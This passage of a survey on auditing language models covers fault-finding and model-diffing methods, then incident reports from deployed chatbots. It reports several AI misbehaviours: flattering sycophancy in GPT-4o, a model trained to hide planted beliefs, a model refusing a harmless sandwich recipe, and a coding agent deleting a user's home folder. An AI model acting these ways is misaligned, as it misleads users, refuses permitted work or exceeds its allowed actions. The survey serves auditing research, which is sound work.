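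Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag in individual maps, so this finding doesn't show that the clustering was necessary. A second finding is better evidence. The deep network needed square pictures, so they had padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. They had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used this padding. SpRAy revealed this reliance, and changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's answers.

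Any fault in the maps carries over to the clusters. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to rely on it. SpRAy would probably have found a watermark cluster for every network, and only edits like those with the Ferrari could have shown which networks relied on the watermark.

### Comparing explanations of old and new data

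A company that monitors a deployed model often doesn't have the correct answers yet, so it can't search for errors. A common substitute is to check whether each input feature still has the same distribution as before. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) check the attributions instead.

One method calculates SHAP values for new cases and for old cases that the model did not train on. It then trains a second classifier to tell from these values alone whether a case is old or new. If this classifier's AUC is clearly above 0.5, the new data has changed how much the features contribute to the model's predictions, and the classifier's weights indicate which features' contributions changed.

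The table compares this test with two simpler ones on four kinds of change. "Yes" means that the test reacts.

| What changes | Each input feature | Predictions | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correlation between two features that the model multiplies | No | Yes | Yes |
| A feature that the model ignores | Yes | No | No |
| Two features, in ways that cancel out in the predictions | Yes | No | Yes |
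| Only the relation between inputs and right answers | No | No | No |

Ordinary input monitoring misses the change in the first row. For example, the shares of informal messages and of short messages could both stay the same while more of the informal messages are short. Mougan and colleagues simulated a change like this by raising the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases, tests of the individual features found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while the SHAP values differed clearly (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

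Monitoring the predictions would also have caught this change. If the model has learned to multiply the two features, the SHAP value of each is half the prediction, so the SHAP values and the prediction change together. When the researchers gradually increased the correlation, the strength of the SHAP signal tracked it with a correlation of 0.99, but one of the prediction tests did nearly as well (0.97). The third row shows the SHAP test's advantage over prediction monitoring more clearly, and the test also identifies the features involved.

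A company that monitors dozens of inputs will often see one of them change, and the SHAP test avoids a false alarm if the model doesn't use that input (second row). Neither the SHAP test nor ShapShift can detect a purely conditional shift (last row), because no test can do so without some correct answers.

The results on real data were less decisive. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict income from data on white Americans, then mixed in a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The SHAP signal followed the size of that share closely (0.98), but so did a plain test of the input features (0.99). In another, they compared Californian data from 2014 with data from several states in 2018. California had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in the contribution of place of birth. A developer could use this result to decide where to look, but not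 to determine whether the predictions for Puerto Rico are worse.

All of these experiments used tables of named features. For free text, somebody would first have to decide what the features are.

### Weak groups that appear by chance

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of case, and a developer measures its accuracy on 1,000 separate groups of 50 cases. On average, the model gets 5 cases in each group wrong. The probability of 12 or more errors in a given group, which means an accuracy of 76% or less, is:

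sum from k = 12 to 50 of C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0032

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases are wrong. With 1,000 groups, about three will score 76% or less by chance. The developer can check whether a low score was due to chance by collecting 50 new cases for each of these groups. If it was, the group's expected accuracy on the new cases is 90%, and the probability that it scores 76% or less again is 0.3%.

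A search can easily cover a thousand groups, because twenty yes-or-no properties, such as "informal" or "mentions a price", already give 1,140 combinations of three.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS that combines fresh data with a check for chance results. For each property, it compares the error rate of cases that have it with that of cases that don't. It then makes decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the cases, which shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings above a given threshold is:

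(L/K) × decoys above the threshold / real properties above the threshold

If 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys are above the threshold, the estimate is (10/200) × 8 / 6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then tests the selected properties on held-out cases, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

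Repantis and colleagues tried this on 160 questions in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to find a code in a set of linked tables. They made half of the questions harder by requiring a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved the long chains.

On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed no pattern among the properties it tested. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points in one case and 46 in the other. A developer would need far more data to rule out moderate faults.

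The decoys may not be worth the trouble. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most kq/L. With q = 0.10 and the same check on fresh cases, this correction confirmed the same six patterns. It also made fewer mistakes when the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. In the benchmark with the most properties, it confirmed at least one pattern in 1.4% of these trials, compared with 8.5% for JANUS.

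### Whether people describe the groups correctly

A search often returns a set of examples, and someone has to say what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to recognise objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students then looked at groups of photographs in which the network often missed an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from another search method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors.

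For each group, a participant looked at 20 photographs and wrote down where the network seemed to do badly. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted the description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

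| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Domino's improvement over random errors was the only statistically significant difference, but people who used its groups were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

How well a description fitted the examples didn't predict whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two search methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the search methods tend to select photographs the network gets wrong. Suppose a network misses 10% of all giraffes, whether or not they stand behind a fence. Among 1,000 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it misses 100, and a search method could show 20 of those. All 20 would fit the description "giraffes behind fences",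 even though the network misses other giraffes just as often.

Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three of them described each group, and for the groups from the search methods, all three descriptions were equivalent only 25% of the time and all different 30% of the time. A developer would collect different data depending on which description they followed.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) acknowledges that some groups found by a search are noise, and ranks the groups by how similar their members are and how consistently the model makes the same mistake. The ranking could help a developer decide which groups to read first, but Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that it can't replace a test on new cases.

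Such a test requires finding more members of the group, which can take a lot of work. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduce this work in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* by asking a person only about the cases whose membership is least certain. On a toxic-comment task, this worked well for several groups with only 2% to 10% of the membership labels.

### Describing differences between texts

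Language models can now write the descriptions. In one approach, they work from the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two collections of documents by calculating, for each feature, the share of documents in each collection that activate it at least once. A language model then turns the largest differences into statements of the form "A is more X than B". *BehaviorBox* (2025) also gives the autoencoder the probabilities that language models assign to each word, so its features can identify kinds of text that one model predicts better than another.

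If one collection contains a model's failures and the other its successes, the statement still has to be converted into an error rate. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 messages, and hedging words appear in 30% of the failures and 10% of the successes. There are then 30 + 90 = 120 hedged messages, and the model fails on 30 of them, or 25%. It fails on 70 of the other 880, or 8%. The model fails about three times as often on hedged messages, but it still handles three-quarters of them correctly, and most of its failures are on messages without hedging.

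A fluent description can also be false, so some newer methods treat it as a hypothesis to test. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to help propose descriptions of faults in image models, then tests them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of how two sets of answers to the same prompts differ. The prompts are grouped by subject, and for each group one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes the differences. A second model, not told which set a new answer came from, scores how well the answer fits the description of each set. The description passes if these scores separate the two sets significantly better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

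To test the method on a known cause, the researchers gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona and left the other copy unchanged. They did this four times for each of 36 personas. In every run, at least one description named the assigned persona, even though that description came from prompts about a different persona.

Almost 99% of the prompt groups produced a description that passed the blinded test, but only about 65% produced one that named the persona. The other passing descriptions usually concerned related but vaguer traits. They also separated new answers quite well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named the persona. Passing the test therefore confirms that a difference is real, but the description may mention only a side effect of what changed.

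### From a group to a cause

If a group of cases is clearly defined, a developer can estimate how many customers a fault affects. Other people can also check the explanation by collecting new cases that fit the definition. If the model does no worse on them than on other cases, the explanation was wrong.

Even a confirmed pattern can lead a developer to the wrong repair, as the questions about linked tables show. One of the five patterns involving long chains combined a long chain with flattened table formatting. The model got 57.5% of these questions wrong, compared with 29.2% of all the others, and the pattern passed both of JANUS's checks. It passed because every question in it had a long chain. Among the 80 long-chain questions, flattened tables went with fewer errors. The model got 23 of the 40 questions with flattened tables wrong, compared with 29 of the 40 without them. A developer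 who saw only the pattern might wrongly conclude that the formatting was partly to blame.

Comparing cases that are alike in other respects, as here, can expose such a mistake if the developer has recorded the trait that matters. Changing the trait, here by giving the model the same questions with the tables in both formats, is a stronger test. Chain length is part of the content, and changing it would change the task, so reading the errors helps more for that trait. In several errors, the model had returned a code from an intermediate table, which suggests that it stopped before the end of the chain.

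Some causes lie outside the cases being explained. The three kinds of weakness planted in the *Domino* tests can all lead to the same report, such as "the model does badly on photographs taken at night". If night photographs were rare in training, the developer needs more of them. If they were mislabeled, adding more with the same errors would not help. If the model relies on a shortcut that fails at night, the developer needs training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. To choose between these repairs, the developer has to examine the night photographs in the training data.

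## Explanations of the whole system, by comparing two versions of a model

A developer who has just retrained a model may want to know what it now does differently, without having a particular fault in mind. Older whole-system explanations don't show this, because they summarise how one model works, usually by ranking its input features.

### Average importance and its blind spot

The usual summary averages the sizes of each feature's SHAP values over the whole dataset:

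importance of feature j = average over all cases of |φⱼ|

Suppose a reference number changes the message-sorting program's score by 1 point in each of 1,000 messages, while slang changes it by 20 points in 30 messages and has no effect on the rest. The average importance is 1 for the reference number and 0.6 for slang, so slang ranks lower even though it has a much larger effect in those 30 messages. The average also hides whether a feature raises or lowers the score, because it uses absolute values to keep positive and negative effects from cancelling.

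*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2023) illustrates the problem with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Bright students in a small minority group tend to study maths, while those in the majority tend to study finance. A program that picks out finance students finds most of the bright students overall but misses those in the minority.

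Chang and colleagues search for the group in which a feature's average importance differs most from its average over everyone. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they found a group that made up about 9% of the training data and was mainly Native American and African American men. The number of prior offences mattered much more to the predictions for this group. The model's accuracy for the group was only about 1% lower than overall, so someone comparing error rates might not have noticed it. But a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7%.

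A feature's average importance can fall even when its effect on a few people grows. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports this for a model that used race as a feature. When the researchers merged the race categories into "Asian" and "everyone else" and retrained the model, the average importance of race fell, but it rose among the few people for whom race was still the most important feature.

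Reporting the average for each group would also help. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) gives one formula that works for a whole population, a subgroup or a single case. But the developer still has to choose the groups and features, which is difficult when a language model writes free text.

### Comparing answers

Model diffing compares two models on the same inputs, so that a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the models. The simplest version compares their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then followed four steps:

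1. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder, converts each difference to an embedding and groups similar ones. "A is longer" and "B is longer" therefore land in the same group.
3. A language model summarises each group as one description, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program assigns the description to the model that most of the differences in the group named. It discards the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

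A language model also acts as a judge, testing each description on 500 new prompts. The judge isn't told which model the description names. For each prompt, it picks whichever of the two models' answers shows the described behaviour more strongly, or picks neither. Frequency is the share of prompts where it picks an answer, and accuracy is the share of those picks that came from the model the description names. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

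The researchers tried this on a Qwen model that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made broadly misaligned. The table shows three of the descriptions. The last column combines the two measures as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which resembles a score from earlier work.

| The fine-tuned model… | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
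| states false or unsupported facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |

The harmful advice appeared in only 17 of the 500 comparisons. A developer who sorted the list by the combined score would see it last, which is a good reason to keep the two measures separate.

The method failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user is a woman. The model showed this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but few ordinary prompts reveal it. Another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to do so. Even on those, the original and fine-tuned models each assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. Prompts about clothes might have worked better, but a developer would need to suspect the assumption before choosing them.

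### Comparing token probabilities

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to say something without the change showing up in its answers. If a word's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, the word will still almost never appear in a few thousand answers. But the tenfold increase is visible in the model's logits, the next-token scores that it converts into probabilities.

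Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of the base model it came from. For each possible next token v after a text x, they calculate:

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

The method's recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. It then reports the 100 tokens that appear on the most lists. Both models need the same tokenizer, and the developer needs the logits for the whole vocabulary.

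A second version separates the effects of training on several subjects. It puts the increases in a table M, with one row per position and one column per token, and sets everything outside the top 100 in each row to zero. It then looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to M:

M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a group of tokens, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. Tokens that rise at the same positions tend to end up in the same group. Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model trained on synthetic documents that made false claims about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly contained coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, which matched the headings in the training documents. The groups therefore reflected the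 documents' layout as well as their subjects.

In another test, the researchers diluted the cake documents with up to twice as much ordinary text. They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between two models' internal activity on unrelated text and translates it into words. At every level of dilution, more of Diff Mining's tokens than ADL's were relevant to cakes. A language model that could question both models also identified the training subject better with Diff Mining's list than with ADL's.

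The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that was given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, it found "chocolate", which matches the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

The researchers already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against, so this result is less informative than it may appear. A developer without the list would learn that chocolate had become more prominent, but not that the model might add it to recipes. The top 52 tokens also included digits and common words such as "for" and "to", which match almost any subject.

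The choice of reference text affected which beliefs appeared. With multilingual text, the top token was "color", followed by several colour words. These matched a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. Ordinary English web text had not revealed this belief. With school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

### Comparing internal activity

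Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by using a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. However, a feature may also become more active because the model is reading different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects by retraining the base model's autoencoder in stages. The autoencoder trains first on the base model reading the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model reading the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning data. Any change in the first stage must come from the text, because that stage still uses the base model.

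A crosscoder instead learns one set of features for both models at once:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researchers record their internal activity, a and b, usually from a middle layer.
2. The crosscoder converts a and b into scores for thousands of features, averages the two sets of scores, and keeps only the highest. Call the result z.
3. It uses z to reconstruct each model's activity with a separate table of weights: â = W_A z and b̂ = W_B z.
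4. Training adjusts the crosscoder to reduce both errors, a − â and b − b̂. The version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives them equal weight.
5. After training, the researchers compare how much each feature contributes to the two reconstructions.

If d_A and d_B are a feature's weights for the two models, the comparison in the last step is:

R = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

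A value near 1 means the feature belongs to model A, a value near 0 means it belongs to model B, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it. To find out what a feature does, researchers read the texts that activate it most, then strengthen or weaken it while the model writes.

Shared features help to reconstruct both models, so training favours them. This is a problem after narrow fine-tuning, when the two models are almost identical and the differences barely affect the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a third error to the training, which measures how well the crosscoder predicts the difference b − a using only the features set aside as not shared. The method also has both models read answers that each model wrote, which gives the crosscoder more examples of how the models differ.

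They tested this on ten models with known fine-tuning, including models with false beliefs, emergent misalignment or a secret word. For each model, they examined the three features with the most extreme values of R. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models, while older crosscoders found one in only four to six. In the cake case, strengthening the feature made even the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise correctly denied.

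To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of a model. All the features that were free to differ had values of R between 0.492 and 0.506, as they should. But this is an easy test, because identical models have identical activity on every text. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a better check, since it would differ from the original without having the fault.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extend the method to models with different architectures. They match up stretches of text, because the models may split words differently. They also divide the features in advance into three sets: shared, only for model A, and only for model B. A feature in the model A set can't help reconstruct model B, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

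The researchers tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Their version recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts, but it also usually produced more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a serious difference is worse than checking a false one.

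They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. One feature specific to Qwen controlled its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one specific to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Changing either feature strongly affected its own model but barely affected the other. The researchers had expected political differences, but in another comparison they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

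The search doesn't always find the same features. In three training runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American one appeared only twice. Even when a feature belongs to only one model, the other model may still represent the same concept differently.

### A simple method against an autoencoder

Kempf and colleagues also compared their method with the one from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which they applied to the two models' answers.

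The researchers used three criteria. They measured generalization by accuracy and frequency on new prompts. For interestingness, three language models rated from 1 to 5 how much each difference would matter if it were real. For abstraction level, a description of single tokens scored 1 and a description of broad behaviour scored 5.

The two methods performed about equally well on the first two criteria. Both averaged over 87% accuracy on the Qwen and Gemma models. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no planted difference, the autoencoder method was more accurate (72.3% against 63.4%). It also scored slightly higher for interestingness on Qwen (2.71 against 2.24). Both methods found the harmful advice in Qwen, and both missed the gender assumption in Gemma.

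The methods differed most clearly in abstraction, where the simple method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 and the autoencoder method between 2.4 and 3.5. For the preview version of Gemini, for example, the simple method produced the description "uses tables", while the autoencoder method identified more of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw those tables. More abstract descriptions are easier to understand but harder to check with a program. The researchers counted the tables and found them in 13.9% of the preview version's answers, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's.

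The study included only two models whose training was known, so it provides little evidence of how often either method misses a difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the descriptions for both methods and also judged them, so both methods are limited by what it fails to notice.

Researchers who study internal activity can also reply that this comparison did not test their approach. The autoencoder belonged to Llama 3.3 70B, which only read the other models' answers, so both methods worked from outputs and could not detect anything the answers didn't show. Kempf and colleagues accept that access to the model's internals, which they didn't try, could plausibly have revealed the gender assumption. In the secret-word test, by contrast, Kassem and colleagues found a feature that responded most strongly to texts mentioning gold, the word the model had learned to hint at but never say.

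Unlike a list of descriptions, crosscoders also let researchers test whether a feature plays a causal role inside the model, by changing the feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

The first reply is less persuasive as an argument for crosscoders in particular, because token probabilities can also reveal what is missing from a model's output. Diff Mining found "selfies" and "photos" for a model whose output concealed the word "smile". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods by how highly each ranked a word that names a planted behaviour. On the standard versions of the paper's models, Diff Mining did as well as any method based on weights or internal activity. Kempf and colleagues had less success with probabilities when they looked for the points in an answer where two models' next-token predictions differed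 most, and found mainly differences in formatting.

A developer could start by comparing the two versions' answers, which needs no special access, and then run Diff Mining on several kinds of text. Training a crosscoder takes more work (Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens), but it may be worthwhile when the developer suspects hidden behaviour or wants to test a mechanism.

### Differences without a known cause

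These methods are mainly useful for revealing differences nobody thought to test for, such as the copyright refusals. They also produce many unimportant results. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features they found in only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend their method as a first screening. The raters gave the extra tables in Gemini the lowest possible score for interestingness. Someone still has to read the results and decide which differences are worth testing.

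A difference between the two models may be real and important but have little to do with the suspected fault. The Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens after fine-tuning, compared with 496 before. This could be an effect of the bad advice, or the model may have copied the length of the training answers. Comparing it with a second model, fine-tuned on good advice of the same length, could separate these explanations, which a comparison with the original model can't do.

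Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls of this kind. Each of their main models had a hidden behaviour that a cue in the prompt switched on, and each control was trained on the same prompts, including the cue, but with normal answers. One method ranked the cue first or second among all tokens in some of the main models, but it ranked the cue just as highly in a control. The high ranking therefore showed only that fine-tuning had made the model respond to the cue internally, not that the cue triggered anything harmful.

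Even a correct description of a new behaviour may not help a developer find the examples that caused it. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a model that had learned a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. The method returned "cats", "kitten" and "pet". A developer who searched the training data for cats would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the preference came from somewhere else. Retraining the model without the number sequences would identify them as the cause, even if nobody could see anything about cats in them.

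## Reports from deployed systems

Researchers tested many of the methods described so far on models with planted faults. A company that runs a chatbot usually starts from users' complaints instead, and several things may have changed since the chatbot last behaved well. A few companies have published accounts of how they looked for the cause.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

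The pattern was hard to notice in single answers, because one "little goblin" in a reply looks harmless. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

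These counts cover the whole system, so they can show that something changed but not where in the system it changed. They also don't separate the new model's habits from changes in what users were writing about. OpenAI did not find the counts especially alarming at the time.

Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated in one subset of responses. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with a hidden instruction to use playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)).

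OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but two other possible explanations don't imply a fault in training. The instruction itself might have led the model to mention creatures, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often.

OpenAI therefore examined the scores that the model's answers had received during reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with either word higher.

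Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks. But answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward could have favoured that playfulness instead. Replacing only the creature with another noun and scoring the answer again would show which one the reward favoured, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. This matters for the fix because a reward for playfulness in general could encourage other tics once the goblins are gone. OpenAI did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

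The reward applied only with the Nerdy instruction, so it didn't obviously explain why goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the instruction, and both rose by nearly the same proportion, so a doubling in one would come with a near doubling in the other. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from answers with the instruction to answers without it. It also suggests a feedback loop, in which rewarded answers that mentioned creatures became fine-tuning examples and strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that contained the two words.

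OpenAI measured the concentration of creature words in one personality, the reward scores, the parallel rise in these words with and without the Nerdy instruction, and their presence in the fine-tuning data. It inferred that the Nerdy reward caused the rise elsewhere and that reused answers carried it into later models. The inference is plausible because controlled experiments show that training under one condition can change behaviour in others. However, a different part of the training might have favoured creature words with and without the instruction, which would also produce a parallel rise. Training one model with the Nerdy reward and one without it would test this, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

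After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. This was almost certain to happen, since that personality had produced most of the mentions. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the instruction alone can't explain the habit.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. For Codex, the company added an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to talk about such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppresses the symptom by changing the input. A model trained after both changes would test the explanation better, though it couldn't show whether the reward or the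 filtered data mattered more.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more thorough. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and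 thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI restored the previous version within days. This supports the claim that the update caused the flattery, but it can't show which part of the update was responsible. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model, each trained several times. OpenAI reports no such tests and calls its explanation an early assessment.

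Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Few of these reports include a real control like this. But the test measured how much people liked the model, and flattery can raise that number. None of the formal checks used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the test had liked it.

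OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its checks. A fault is much easier to test for once somebody has named it. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for two deceptive behaviours that it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

### Faults in the software around the model

A model's answers can change even if its training and its users' messages stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of worse answers from Claude models to three faults in the software that runs them.

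The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on August 5, 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai or Chinese word might appear in an English answer. The third was a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. It could make the software drop the most probable next token.

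Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Rare faults also have little effect on an average score. Suppose misrouting lowered accuracy on the affected requests from 90% to 60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.24 points, while chance typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1 point.

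About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none, which also made user complaints confusing.

The compiler bug could spoil an answer to a prompt that had worked a moment earlier, so explaining a single output would not have helped. It was more useful to look at all the requests that had gone to a particular kind of server. Grouping requests by their text would probably miss such a pattern, so a company has to record which machine handled each one.

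In 2026, Anthropic investigated another decline, this time in Claude Code and two related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes, none of which involved new training.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | It seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | It was forgetful and repetitive |
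| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | It wrote worse code |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The last change, an instruction about style, affected content. It limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

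This comparison keeps the model and the questions the same, so it is better evidence of a cause than the timing of complaints. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and running many can produce a small drop by chance. Anthropic also says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions.

Other investigations found no single main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex by testing one hypothesis after another. Two months of changes to the instructions were harmless. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Performance also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, which happened in a growing share of sessions. Users were also connecting more external tools. Some of the decline may therefore have come from a change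 in inputs, but the team doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

The team also found that Codex's answers sometimes switched language in the middle of a sentence. The cause was a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The fault that put Thai words into Claude's answers looked similar but had a different cause, which is another reason not to diagnose a fault from one answer.

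Hidden instructions can also change without the user's knowledge. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive messages. Elon Musk at first said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company later blamed an update that brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours.

A subset can also be defined by a combination of settings. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files while running in Codex. In most cases, users had given the model full access without the usual protections, and it tried to redirect the setting that identifies the user's home folder, then deleted that folder by mistake. Developers can use this explanation to decide which protection to require, but it is based on a handful of reports and doesn't include the rate of deletions among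 all sessions with those settings.

### Whether GPT-4 had got worse

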